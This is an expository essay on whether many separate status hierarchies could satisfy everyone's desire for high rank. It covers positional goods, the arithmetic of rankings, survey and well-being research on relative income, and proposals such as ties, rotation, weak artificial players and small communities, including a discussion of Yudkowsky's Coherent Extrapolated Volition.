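# Many status hierarchies: can everyone's desire for high rank be satisfied at once?

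## Why desires for rank seem to conflict

Most people care about where they stand relative to others, some a great deal. They want to be the most respected doctor in the hospital, to win the weekend chess tournament, or to earn more than their neighbours. These desires differ from the desire for food or warmth because nobody can rise on a single ranking unless somebody else falls. Several philosophers and social theorists have suggested that having many separate rankings would soften or even remove this conflict, since a person who stands low on one could stand high on another. Whether they are right depends on what exactly people want when they want high rank.

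*Status* is a person's standing in the eyes of others, compared with that of other people. *Be careful what you wish for*, a psychology study of people who seem to want status, similarly defines it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. It calls the desire for status a fundamental human motive that is stronger in some people than in others. *Esteem* is the favourable judgement others make of a person for some quality or achievement. It need not be comparative, since an audience can admire all four members of a string quartet without admiring any of them less. Status arises when people ask who deserves more esteem.

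Being liked is different from having status. *Desperately Seeking Status*, a study of narcissism, describes status as a person's "vertical" position in a hierarchy and inclusion as a "horizontal" position in a community. Its example is Homer Simpson, who is well liked but has little or no status. Everyone in a village can be fully included. Equal citizenship is also open to everyone. Cass (2023) argues in *Positional Goods and Social Equality* that people can share one rank as citizens, with the same basic liberties, while famous actors and athletes are esteemed far more than everyone else.

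A *scale* is a ranking of people by some quality, such as chess skill or wealth. A *rank desire* is a desire whose satisfaction depends on where one stands relative to others. A runner's desire to win the gold medal is a rank desire, unlike a desire to finish in under three hours.

Suppose that Mira and Tom belong to the same chess club and each wants to be its best player, strictly better than everyone else. If one is ahead, the other's desire is not satisfied, and if they are level, neither desire is. Better coaching would improve both players' chess, but they still couldn't both be the best. However many people want sole first place, at most one can have it. In a passage that Cass quotes, John Rawls made the general point about status that "not everyone can have the highest rank", and that anyone who seeks a higher rank in effect supports a scheme that gives others a lower one.

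A tie could satisfy both Mira and Tom if they relaxed their desires so that sharing first place counted. Cass considers this approach for Olympic medals and doubts that it gives competitors what they wanted, because a medal that everyone receives no longer identifies the single best performer. Some desires for rank are weaker from the start, such as the desire to do well on some scale or other, and these do not conflict in the same way.

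### Positional goods

Economists and philosophers usually discuss the problem in terms of *positional goods*, a phrase with two main meanings. The economist Fred Hirsch coined it in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but didn't define it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term, unless quality falls. The limit may be physical, as with Old Master paintings, because nobody can produce another. It may also be social. A leadership post divided among a committee is no longer the post the candidates wanted, and a holiday spot is no longer undiscovered once enough people have found it.

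Economic growth brings more cars and refrigerators but hardly any more of these goods. Who gets them therefore depends on relative income or, for jobs, relative qualifications. If two houses come up for sale in a sought-after neighbourhood, the two highest bidders get them, and a pay rise for everybody mostly raises the price.

Hirsch's account does not require anyone to care about rank. A family may want a house by the shore purely for the sea, but because the shore has a fixed length, they will still have to compete with others on relative income. Tyssedal stresses this point. It limits what having many hierarchies could achieve, because new ways of winning esteem do not help people who just want to live by the sea.

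In a 2006 article, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave the phrase its other meaning, calling a good positional when its value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution of that good. According to an abstract of the work that Brighouse had posted earlier, in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), such goods combine concerns about absolute amounts with concerns about relative ones. Education is their main example. A bachelor's degree helps a job applicant more when few rivals have one. If the neighbours graduate too, the first graduate still has the degree, but it is less useful for getting a job. A seaside house can be positional in Hirsch's sense because builders cannot make more coast, and in Brighouse and Swift's sense because its owner values it less once friends acquire bigger ones.

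Brighouse and Swift concluded that taking some of a positional good away from those at the top benefits those below, at least in one respect. Tyssedal disagrees and offers a counterexample. Ten people compete for three attractive jobs, and the three with the most education get them. If everyone's education were reduced to the level of the least educated person, employers would choose by some other criterion, and seven people would still go without. Changing the means of competition may change who is disappointed, but not how many people are.

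More attractive jobs would change that number, which is why Cass calls education only "position-sensitive". Its link to a good career can change, because an economy can create better jobs and employers can give less weight to surplus credentials. First place in a race is "position-defined", because the good is ranking above the others. Nobody can add sole first places to a given race or win it without outranking the rest. Desires for rank are desires for position-defined goods. The economist Robert Frank, whom Tyssedal quotes, wrote that the top places in any ranking are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic".

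### Zero-sum and win-lose competition

Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game, and many later writers have used the same label. Drissen (2023), in *A Losing Game*, objects that the label is almost always false of positional goods in Brighouse and Swift's sense. A competition is *zero-sum* when gains and losses add up to zero. Drissen imagines two politicians, Ana and Ben, who both want to lead their party. Ana has dreamed of the job all her life, while Ben would quite like it. If Ana wins, she gains more than Ben loses. Her gain would equal his loss only if they valued the post equally, and there is no reason to expect that.

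Drissen argues that even if value should not depend on how people feel, gains and losses still do not cancel out when value means access to things such as power, housing or jobs. A gain of 5 for one party can come with a loss of 1 or 10 for the other. For example, when wealthy households compete for larger houses, they gain a little prestige but drive up prices, which may force poorer residents out of the neighbourhood.

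She proposes calling such competitions *win-lose*, because one party's gain always comes at another's cost, though the total can be positive or negative. The distinction matters morally because a utilitarian, who cares only about the total, would have to be indifferent to all positional competitions if they were zero-sum. But a utilitarian can welcome a win-lose contest that yields +5 and −1, and so can someone who counts the worse-off party's losses double, since 5 still exceeds 2. A contest can also destroy value overall, which was Hirsch's chief complaint. "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," he wrote, and competitors who all spend more and more on education or housing likewise end up in the same order as before.

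Drissen concedes that if Ana and Ben compete for status alone, without the salary, the power to make decisions or any other benefit, and care about it equally, their competition may well be zero-sum. She thinks this case is too abstract to be useful, because in real life status always comes attached to something, such as a job, a house or a car.

Places in a ranking do trade off exactly, though. In a club of *n* players with no ties, the places always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so if Mira climbs from fourth to second, the players she overtakes drop two places between them. But Drissen shows that the worth of those places to the people who hold them does not trade off exactly, so some arrangements could make competition for rank much less painful overall without creating another top place.

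### Desires that cannot all come true

Neither label settles whether people can all have what they want. Ana's victory may produce a large total, but Ben is still not the leader. The relevant question is whether their desires are *jointly satisfiable*, meaning that at least one possible state of the world would satisfy all of them.

Bertrand Russell (1954), in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, borrowed the word "compossible" from Leibniz for desires that the same state of affairs can satisfy. If a man and a woman want to marry each other, both can succeed, but if two men want to marry the same woman, at least one must be disappointed. Similarly, two partners can both see their firm prosper, but two rivals who each want to be richer than the other have conflicting desires for rank and cannot both succeed.

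People's desires can be compatible even in a zero-sum game. When two people divide ten coins, every coin one gains is a coin the other loses. If each wants at least four, a five–five split satisfies both. If each wants more than the other, no split satisfies both, though only their desires have changed. In larger groups, desires can be compatible in pairs but not all together. If three people each want one of the top two places on a scale, any two of them can succeed together, but all three cannot.

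Russell preferred compossible desires because they generally allow more satisfaction in total, and he proposed to call a desire right to the extent that it can be compossible with others. By that test, the wish to outdo everyone else is about as bad as a desire can be. He admitted that compossible desires don't always allow more total satisfaction, and the case of Ana and Ben is an example. If only Ben had wanted the job, no desires would have clashed, but the satisfaction available might still have been smaller than Ana's. Russell's test also takes people's circumstances as given, whereas defenders of plural hierarchies want to change those circumstances so that people can keep roughly their present ambitions and conflict less often.

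### What people would jointly want

Whether everyone's desires can be satisfied together matters especially to any procedure that is supposed to act on everyone's wishes at once. In the best-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

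"Extrapolated" refers to the better conditions. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his request but fail to help him, since he would have chosen box B had he known. CEV applies this correction to everyone, based on what they would want if they not only knew more but also thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, his extrapolated wishes do not include the murder.

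Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are neither self-contradictory nor unpredictable and no strong disagreement counters them. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. He also wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create, and asked for more consensus before the AI steers humanity towards one specific future than before it rules one out.

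Suppose that after reflection every person still wants to be the most esteemed person alive. Everyone would say "I want to be first", but each would mean a different world. The AI would face billions of incompatible instructions, each supported by one person and opposed by everyone else. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, in which an imaginary man named Dennis thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky asks bystanders what general policy the AI's builders should adopt towards such demands, and deletes the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. Dennis's claim fails this test. Yudkowsky uses the test to choose the AI's starting procedure, not to combine people's wishes, but a wish to be first fails in the same way, because nothing remains for others to endorse once the name is deleted.

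Later in the same essay, he loosened the rules. He treated the principles about coherence and influence as possible features of a pleasant future society, and said that the starting procedure should include them only if they do not hinder its improvement. This revision does not remove the difficulty with rank, because no rule for combining wishes, whether by vote, compromise or consensus, can let two people each hold sole first place on the same scale at the same time. Reflection might, however, weaken the desire for first place or change its object, and people who disagree about rank may agree about much else. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge among the proposal's main problems, and for desires for rank the obstacle is logical as well as psychological.

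Three proposals would change the social setting in which people pursue rank. Smaller communities would create more top places, because each community has its own best singer and most trusted adviser. Yudkowsky took up this idea in a later essay, "Dunbar's Function". More domains of esteem would let people excel at different things and judge themselves mainly by what they do well. Cass attributes the idea of judging oneself this way to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Separate spheres would stop people from using high rank in one area of life, such as wealth, to gain it in others, such as politics or education. Cass connects this proposal with Michael Walzer's "blocked exchanges".

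## Which desires for rank can be satisfied together and which cannot

More communities, domains of esteem and separate spheres would give people more places in which to rank highly. Whether this helps a particular person depends on which scale they want to rank highly on, whom they want to be compared with, who they want to do the judging, and how high is high enough for them. A change in any of these can turn a desire that must conflict with other people's into one that need not.

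### Scale, comparison group, judge and height

Suppose Mira and Tom belong to the same chess club. Mira may want to be its best player at slow chess and accept nothing else. This is a *single-scale desire*, a desire to rank highly on one particular scale that others also want to top. The scale can also be broad, such as wealth or overall standing. Or Mira may want to be the best at something she values, and be just as happy to lead the club at blitz, the fast form of the game. This is a *some-scale desire*. If Tom also has a some-scale desire, they can both be satisfied if Mira leads at blitz and Tom at slow chess. But Tom has to value the scale he leads, so being the best at stacking chairs would not satisfy him if he thought it was silly.

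A person's *reference group* is the set of people they compare themselves with. If Mira and a player from another club each want to be first only within their own club, both can succeed. If both want to be first in the country, at most one can. Some people care only about beating a single rival. Mira might be content to finish nineteenth as long as Tom finishes twentieth. Beating anyone else would not satisfy her, so if Tom also wants to finish ahead of her, at most one of them can get what they want.

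Whether desires for rank can be satisfied together also depends on who does the ranking. Mira prizes attack and Tom prizes patience in the endgame. A person's *weighting* is how much they count each quality when judging how people compare. Mira and Tom may each correctly think "I am the better player" by their own weighting, so if each wants only to come first in their own judgement, both succeed. Both can also succeed if each wants the other to think them the better player, because Mira could judge Tom better while Tom judges Mira better. But they cannot both succeed if Mira wants them to agree that she is better and Tom wants them to agree that he is, or if both want to top a newspaper columnist's single ranking of the club.

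Hobbes argued in *De Cive* (1651) that if all men have glory, "no man hath it", because glory, like honour, consists in comparison. This is true of honour if it means a high place in a ranking that everyone shares. But Hobbes described glory as a good opinion of oneself, and twenty players can each believe they are the best in the room. They may all be right if they weigh the criteria differently, but if they all mean the results of this year's championship, at least nineteen of them are wrong. A player who wrongly believes she won may feel contented, but her desire to win has not been satisfied.

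Finally, people differ in how high a rank they want. In a club of twenty, a member may want to be first, in the top tenth (the best two), above the median (the best ten), or merely not last. Many people may not be aiming very high. A University of Vermont report on research by the economist Sara Solnick uses the catchphrase "just ahead of the Joneses" for how Americans want to compare economically with their neighbours.

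### The limit on one scale

A player's rank is one more than the number of players above them. Among twenty players with no ties, each rank from 1 to 20 has exactly one holder. Training or luck can change who holds which rank, but not which ranks are available. The same is true for any number of people, so at most one can be first, at most a tenth can be in the top tenth, and at most half can be above the median.

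Even the most modest of these desires cannot be satisfied for everyone at once, because somebody must be last. A person's *percentile rank* is the share of the group that stands below that person. In this club it runs from 95 per cent for the best player to 0 for the worst, with an average of 47.5 per cent. That average cannot improve, even if every member doubles in strength.

More members of a group can be above average than above the median, if "average" means the arithmetic mean. If nineteen members each earn 3,000 euros a month and the twentieth earns nothing, the mean is 2,850 euros and nineteen people are above it. But all twenty can't be above the mean, because if everyone earned more than a certain amount, the mean would also be higher than that amount.

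People with different ambitions can sometimes all be satisfied on one scale. Suppose each of *n* members has a lowest acceptable rank. Everyone can have an acceptable rank exactly when, for every *k* from 1 to *n*, at most *k* members insist on rank *k* or better. The condition is necessary because only *k* members can hold rank *k* or better. It is also sufficient, because ranking the members from most to least demanding then gives everyone an acceptable rank. If the member at rank *j* found that rank too low, that member and the *j* − 1 members ranked above would all insist on rank *j* − 1 or better, which the condition rules out.

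For example, the club can satisfy one member who insists on first place, four who insist on the top five, five who insist on the top ten, nine who only want to avoid last place, and one who does not care. If a second member insisted on first place, the club could not satisfy everyone. So a few very ambitious people need not cause conflict if others are content with less.

Desires to outrank particular people follow a different rule. Suppose six families live around a green, and each wants to be richer than the family on its left. Any five can succeed, but not all six, because each family would then be richer than the next all the way round, and so richer than itself. On a single scale without ties, such desires can all be satisfied exactly when they never form a circle. Mira and Tom, who each want to outrank the other at slow chess, form the smallest possible circle. Inventing more games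 does not help them as long as they both care about slow chess.

Some-scale desires, which are desires to rank high on at least one scale, can all be satisfied if there are enough scales, because the limit on high places applies to each scale separately. In a group of twenty, each scale has two places in its top tenth. Ten scales with a different pair at the top of each would put everyone in a top tenth, while nine scales would have only eighteen such places. With twenty scales, everyone could be first on one. These examples show that such an arrangement is possible, which is all that joint satisfiability requires, but not that it is likely. If there are ten scales and the same two members lead on all of them, the other eighteen are not in the top tenth of any.

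### Wealth, power, pianists, siblings and admiration

Real ambitions are often harder to classify. Relative wealth looks like the clearest example of a desire for rank on a single scale, because money puts everyone in one order and leaves people little room to weigh things differently. If two neighbouring families each want to be the richer, a gardening prize helps only if one of them would accept that instead. But an accountant who compares herself with other accountants and a farmer who compares himself with other farmers can each be the richest in their group. People may also want to be richer than others simply to outbid them for one of Hirsch's scarce houses by the sea.

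Political power is different because it is power over other people. If Ana decides about a town's schools and Ben decides about its roads, each has power over the other in one matter, and both have what they want if they wanted only to run something important. If both want the last word on the schools, at most one can have it. Two people in the same country who each want to command everyone and obey nobody cannot both get what they want, however many offices there are.

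Someone who wants to be the best pianist alive wants to rank first in piano playing among everyone in the world. At most one pianist can hold that place on any one ranking, but the desire does not specify who does the ranking. Listeners who prize Bach and listeners who prize Liszt may name different people, so two pianists could each be the best in the judgement of the audience they care about. If both want every informed listener to rank them first, at most one can succeed.

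If two sisters each want to be their father's favourite, at least one must fail, because he can't prefer each to the other. Being their mother's favourite would satisfy a sister who lost out only if she didn't mind which parent preferred her. Often, though, a child just wants not to be loved less than her sister, and equal love would satisfy both. *Money and Success*, a survey study of siblings and birth order, found that adults cared most about how their income and success at work compared with those of friends, less about the comparison with parents and least about the comparison with siblings. But people whose parents had often compared them with their siblings cared more about relative position in general. This may be because parental comparison teaches people to care about rank, or because people who care about rank remember the comparisons better.

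Wanting to be admired can mean wanting esteem or wanting overall standing. Everyone in a town could conceivably have esteem, with each person admiring everyone else for something. But at most half the town can have overall standing, which means being more admired than most people there. Even wide admiration for everyone may not be possible, because people have limited time to admire others. If each person can follow the work of at most a hundred others, then people have at most a hundred admirers each on average, so they cannot all have a thousand. This limit comes from attention rather than rank, so it would remain even if nobody compared themselves with anyone.

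### What people choose in surveys

Economists have tried to find out how much people care about relative position by asking them to choose between imaginary worlds. In the best-known survey, reported in *Is more always better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. Researchers call the first answer *positional* and the second *absolute*. Anyone who gives the positional answer accepts half the income in order to earn more than others.

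Solnick and Hemenway asked about other goods in the same way. Their respondents were especially positional about physical attractiveness and intelligence and least so about vacation time, according to extracts in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In a second survey, published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional matters. People seem to want to outrank others in some things, such as attractiveness, but to want other things, such as vacation time, mostly for their own sake.

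Most later surveys of this kind used classes of students or other convenience samples. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 adults in Germany online in December 2022. Respondents could choose a monthly net income of 3,000 euros while others received 2,000, or 4,000 euros while others received 6,000, with the same prices in both cases. They could also state no preference.

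Of the six items, income drew the highest share of positional answers, at 32.8 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. Positional answers outnumbered absolute ones only for the intelligence of one's own child. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to give positional answers on every item except debt, which suggests that the question does measure concern with standing. Behringer and colleagues suspect that some respondents chose the higher income because they felt short of money. If so, the income figure understates how many people care about rank.

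These questions cover only part of the classification. In the German survey, "others" meant average other people, so a positional answer shows that the respondent wants to be above average, but not whether they would like to be first. Each question also covers only one good, so the answers don't show whether someone who wants to out-earn others would accept being the best singer in town instead.

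Both surveys also lacked an option in which everyone was equal. A person who hates being behind but has no wish to be ahead would still choose to have $50,000 while others have $25,000, because everyone else is ahead in the other world. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, repeated the design with an extra option to separate the dislike of being behind from the wish to be ahead, and found that most participants expressed egalitarian preferences. Celse and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, reported the same for several aspects of health.

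In *Greed and Social Preferences*, Macko (2025) asked 137 online participants, whose average age was under 29, to choose between having more than others, having the same as others, and having less than others. The first two options gave the participant the same amount, and the third gave them a larger amount. The table shows how many people chose each option for eight of the eleven goods.

| Good | More than others | A larger amount, but less than others | The same as others |
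|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 51 | 39 | 47 |
| Income | 51 | 32 | 54 |
| Child's intelligence | 57 | 21 | 59 |
| Own intelligence | 53 | 24 | 60 |
| Appearance | 44 | 29 | 64 |
| Own education | 24 | 53 | 60 |
| Own health | 25 | 58 | 54 |
| Sleep | 20 | 80 | 37 |

Equality was the most common answer for eight of the eleven goods, but a majority never chose it, so the result is weaker than Celse's. The positional and equal options differ only in what other people get, so anyone who chose the positional option over the equal one preferred others to have less, with no gain to themselves. For income, 51 of the 137 did so, and their desires conflict with one another, while the 54 who chose equality could all have what they want at once.

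The sample is too small and too young to show how common each desire is in any country. Still, Macko's and Celse's results suggest that not every positional answer in the older surveys reflects a wish to be on top.

### Income rank and life satisfaction

Researchers have also studied whether people with higher incomes relative to others are more satisfied with their lives. *Money and Happiness* (Boyce, Brown and Moore, 2010) analysed 86,679 observations of about 12,000 British adults between 1997 and 2004. Each person was given a relative rank of (*i* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *i* is their position counting up from the lowest income and *n* is the size of the group, so the poorest person scores 0 and the richest 1. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7.

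The highest earners were 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than the lowest, after allowing for age, health-related disability, employment and other circumstances. When Boyce and colleagues included both income rank and income in the same analysis, only rank was still associated with satisfaction. The same happened when they ranked people only against others of the same region, of similar age, or of the same gender and education. They concluded, as the one-scale limit would suggest, that economic growth might not make people any happier, because "there are fixed amounts of rank in society".

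Some of their own results are reasons for caution. The analysis with rank explained 8.38 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction and the analysis with income explained 8.26 per cent, a very small basis for preferring one to the other. When they followed the same people over time, the coefficient for rank was 0.06, about a fifth of its size in the main analysis, though still statistically significant. A follow-up note, *Additional analyses*, reports that the conclusion holds under several other ways of treating the data.

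The claim that only rank matters depends on how researchers group people and what they control for. FitzRoy and Nolan (2021), in *Income Status and Life Satisfaction*, used the same British panel, extended to 2017, and compared people with others of similar age, sex, education and region. Rank mattered, but so did income itself and, usually, the average income of the reference group. This held even when they restricted the data to roughly the original years. When they grouped people by age alone and left out health, as the earlier study had, income was again not statistically significant.

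FitzRoy and Nolan also point out an implausible consequence of that claim. If income matters only through rank, raising the incomes of the poorest households without changing their order would not make them more satisfied. A higher average income in the reference group was associated with less satisfaction among older people but more among people under 45, perhaps because young people see others' success as a sign of their own prospects.

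Within one country, rank and income rise together so closely that it is hard to tell their effects apart. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, separated them by comparing more than 90,000 people in 109 countries, since an income that is high in one country may be low in another. People at the top of their country's income distribution rated their lives almost one point higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people at the bottom. Once the analysis included rank, income itself had no significant association with these ratings. In most countries, the ratings were related to how many people earned more, but not to how much more they earned. That fits a desire for rank better than a dislike of large income gaps.

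The result did not hold in the 2017–2018 survey round, and rank was no longer significant when Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues adjusted incomes for household size. They warn that the data cannot establish causation, since satisfied people may go on to earn more.

These findings don't settle whether people want income rank in particular. Boyce and colleagues suggest that income rank may stand in for social rank more generally. Across the 109 countries, the association between income rank and life evaluation was about 80 per cent smaller in those with the highest civic engagement, where people more often volunteer and help others, than in those with the lowest. Perhaps people in the more engaged countries gain standing in other ways and so mind a low income less, as one would expect of some-scale desires. Or perhaps they care less about rank of any kind. Studies that measure only income cannot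 separate these explanations, and the difference is crucial to whether having many hierarchies can satisfy the desire for rank.

People may care whether others know their rank, as well as about the rank itself. In 2001, Norway put its tax records online, so anyone could easily look up anyone else's income. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in well-being between richer and poorer Norwegians then widened by 29 per cent, according to *Keeping Up With Everybody*, an online overview of research on status. If people wanted only to have more money than others, whether or not anyone knew, publicity would not obviously affect their well-being. They may not have known where they stood before, or they may have minded their neighbours knowing.

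### Ties and thresholds

People with single-scale desires might avoid conflict if the ranking system could change. The club could abandon exact ranks and declare all twenty members equal first. This would satisfy every member who wanted nobody above them, including those who gave the equal answer in the surveys. A complete tie is the only arrangement in which nobody is below anybody. But members who wanted to be above someone, including Mira and Tom, would not get what they wanted.

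A partial tie has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the club sorts its members into three levels and promotes Tom from the bottom level to the middle. Tom now has fewer people above him. Those already in the middle have no more people above them than before, but they are no longer above Tom. This thwarts their desire if they wanted to be above him, but not if they only wanted not to be too far down.

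Ties would do more good than harm if people minded being below others more than they enjoyed being above them. Boyce and colleagues estimated that people give 1.75 times as much weight to comparisons with those above them as to comparisons with those below. But Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two weights in 55 of 88 countries, and their estimates varied from year to year. This argument for ties is therefore weak, though it may hold for some people.

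If becoming a master instead requires reaching a fixed standard of strength, all twenty members could do it. This suits people who want recognition for an achievement but disappoints those who want a title few others have, because each new master makes the title less exclusive. A relative standard, such as being in the top tenth, keeps the title exclusive, but only two members can meet it at once.

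Organisations may also have reasons to avoid ties at the top. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) models an organiser who divides contestants into status categories to get as much work out of them as possible. If the contestants care only about relative position and there are no other prizes, the organiser always does best by putting exactly one person in the top category. So an employer who wants as much effort as possible would not let employees share first place, even if they wanted to.

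### Taking turns

If the club's twenty members take turns as president, one week each, everyone is president once every twenty weeks. This satisfies members who want to hold the post at some time, but not two members who both want it now, or anyone who wants it for life. If the members rotate through all twenty ranks, each spends as long at the bottom as at the top, and everyone's average rank is 10.5. For members who care about their average rank over a lifetime, this is better than a fixed ranking only if they would otherwise have been below the middle, and at most half of them would have been.

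Turn-taking works best for offices, since a group can hand over an office by agreement. It works badly for skill. The club can name Tom this week's best player, but he isn't the best if Mira still beats him. Turns also become very short in large groups. If eight billion people took equal turns as the most esteemed person alive over eighty years, each turn would last about a third of a second.

### Artificial beings in the lower places

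A more speculative solution is to keep the ranking and add artificial beings at the bottom. Suppose the chess club admits programs that always lose to its twenty human members. One program ensures that no human is last. Twenty put every human in the top half, and 180 put every human in the top tenth, since the club then has two hundred players. In general, nine artificial players per person put every human in the top tenth.

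Adding many weak programs to the group can satisfy everyone's desire to be in a given top share of it, but not everyone's desire to be first or to be above a particular person. The programs all rank below the humans, so they don't change the order among the humans, and there is still only one first place. If Mira and Tom each want to outrank the other, adding a million weak programs won't help either of them.

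The club could instead set up twenty separate leagues, each with one human and nineteen programs. Every member would then come first in a league, which would satisfy anyone who just wants to be first in some group. This arrangement would not make Mira the best human player. If the organisers disguised the programs as people, she might believe she was, but she would be wrong, and her desire would still be unfulfilled.

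The outcome also depends on whether people include such opponents in their reference group. Few chess players take pride in beating a program built to lose, and a pianist who wants to be the best alive is unlikely to feel closer to the goal because a thousand machines play badly. More capable artificial beings, with abilities and opinions that people respected, might be worth outranking. But if those beings also wanted high rank, the one-scale limit would apply to them and humans together.

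## Small communities

The best player in a chess club of twenty may be the fifty-thousandth best in the world. Which rank matters more to her depends on whom she compares herself with. Several writers have suggested that people would be more content with their standing if they compared themselves with tens or hundreds of others instead of everyone alive.

### Group size and natural specialization

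Yudkowsky made this case in *Dunbar's Function*. He begins with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Neocortex size explained 76 per cent of the variation in group size among 36 genera. Dunbar extended the trend to a human-sized neocortex and got a group size of 148, usually rounded to 150, with a margin of error from 100 to 230.

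Yudkowsky doesn't take the number 150 literally. A close-knit band of hunter-gatherers typically has 30 to 50 members, and 150 is nearer the size of a set of related bands. Dunbar calculated that primates in a group of 150 would have to spend 43 per cent of their time grooming, so he regarded 150 as an upper limit. In the online game World of Warcraft, the most tightly connected guilds had about 50 members. These figures concern how many people can hold together as a group, and they don't show that the members are happier with their rank.

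Small communities bear on rank because of what Yudkowsky calls the illusion of increased competition. Hardly anyone will run into Bill Gates or Angelina Jolie on a given day, but the media show so many very rich and very attractive people that they seem to make up a large part of the world. People also find it hard to discount a group that is only a tiny fraction of the population. Someone who would have been the best singer in a group of forty now hears the best singers out of billions.

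Yudkowsky agrees that this habit of comparison is an unpleasant part of human nature. But he thinks people should be slow to redesign their emotions, so he also considers their surroundings. He argues that people would find it easier to be the best at something important in a world the size of a hunter-gatherer band.

If the activity didn't have to be important, anyone could become the best at one by inventing it. Being the best at Go means something because many people play it. It is easier to be the best at playing tennis with a football, but that specialization is artificial. Yudkowsky therefore calls a specialization *natural* if it would arise "without an oversupply of potential entrants".

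Under this test, a specialization is natural if someone would need to narrow down that far even as the field's only potential entrant. Isaac Newton could specialize in physics. Today even the world's only physicist couldn't master all of it and would have to choose something like quantum field theory, so that is a natural specialization. A tiny corner of quantum field theory is not a natural specialization if someone chooses it only to stand out from a thousand others in the field.

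The test makes desires for high rank on some scale harder to satisfy than arithmetic alone suggests, because people have to value the scales on which they come first. Yudkowsky thinks the modern world has many more than fifty natural specializations but far fewer than six billion, roughly the world's population when he wrote. If there were a million, at most one person in six thousand could be the best at one of them. In a band of fifty people, fifty specializations would be enough for each person to be the best at one.

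A band of fifty people living on its own might not have fifty specializations, though. Most specializations exist because huge numbers of people cooperate and build on one another's knowledge, and an isolated band would have little use for a quantum field theorist. The proposal is more plausible if people stay in a large society but compare themselves only with a small group. In the long run, Yudkowsky instead hopes that people's ability to keep track of relationships and master complex subjects will grow faster than the population, so that everyone could eventually belong to one real community.

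Commenters on *Dunbar's Function* pointed out that migration is some evidence against the proposal, since many people move to richer countries, where they often rank lower. One commenter knew immigrants to Canada who were despondent for a while because their social position had dropped sharply, even though their incomes had risen. Such people mind losing rank, but they may want other things more.

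### Subcultures

People can also join small communities without moving house, as the essayist Gwern Branwen discusses in *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*. Gwern imagines a single worldwide culture that is obsessed with money and ranks everyone by lifetime earnings. In this culture, talent for piano, cooking or scholarship brings no status, and the average person is miserable because so few can compete with billionaires.

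People can avoid competing with a whole society for status by joining a subculture. A programmer can compare himself with other programmers, only with those who use a style called functional programming, or only with those who use Haskell, a language in that style. Someone who seeks status on the English Wikipedia rather than in American culture at large has a few thousand competitors instead of 300 million.

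But Gwern also writes that being at the bottom of the Wikipedia heap would be fine, as long as one knew where one was. Members of a subculture can know each other's names and praise achievements that mean nothing to outsiders. A group can recognize all its members this way, so a person may gain a great deal by joining even without ranking highly.

Gwern also argues that a person who divides their free time between the mainstream and a subculture is unlikely to do well in either, because sleep and work already take up about two thirds of the day. Some people therefore give up on the mainstream. The extreme case is someone who withdraws from nearly all face-to-face contact, called a *hikikomori* in Japanese.

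A country's common culture may also break up. An American anime fan may have more in common with a Japanese fan than with an American evangelical, and the two Americans may not even agree about evolution.

The remaining drawback is that people may excel at something they overrate. Reaching the top of a field takes enormous effort, and few people make that effort unless they think the field is very important. Gwern infers that the greatest masters of a field are the most likely to overrate it. His example is chess, whose leading figures have recommended it as training for finance or politics on little or no evidence. Being the best at a specialty does not satisfy someone's desire to excel at something worthwhile if they would stop caring about the specialty once they judged its importance accurately.

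Gwern still thinks people should be free to choose their subcultures, but admits that splitting up a culture might only divide the available status.

### What changes when a group divides

Suppose 1,000 people are ranked on one scale, without ties. They then divide into smaller groups, and each person counts only their rank within their own group.

| | One group of 1,000 | 20 groups of 50 | 100 groups of 10 |
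|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Last places | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Median place | about 500th | about 25th | about 5th |
| Average number of people above | 499.5 | 24.5 | 4.5 |
| Average number of people below | 499.5 | 24.5 | 4.5 |
| People in a top tenth | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average share of the other members who rank below | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Dividing 1,000 people into groups of 50 is an improvement if they want a low place number, but not if they want a high percentile. The number of people in a top 25 rises from 25 to 500, while the number in a top tenth stays at 100. The average share of the group that a person outranks falls slightly, from 49.95 to 49 per cent, because people can't outrank themselves and each person is a larger part of a smaller group.

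Everyone can rank *k*th or better if and only if no group has more than *k* members. In groups of ten, everyone is in the top ten, but the person in tenth place is also last. Everyone can be first only if each person is alone in a group, with nobody to outrank.

How the groups form also matters. If people draw lots, the best member of each group of 50 will on average be about 20th in the original ranking. The person who was 500th can expect to be about 25th in the new group and has less than a one in a trillion chance of being first. Nearly all the new first places therefore go to people who already ranked highly.

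If the groups are sorted by ability instead, with the top 50 together, then the next 50 and so on, the person who was 951st comes first in the bottom group. But the person who was 50th, ahead of 95 per cent of the others, is last in the top group. Someone has to be last, and the economist Robert Frank has argued that groups in effect pay people to accept low rank.

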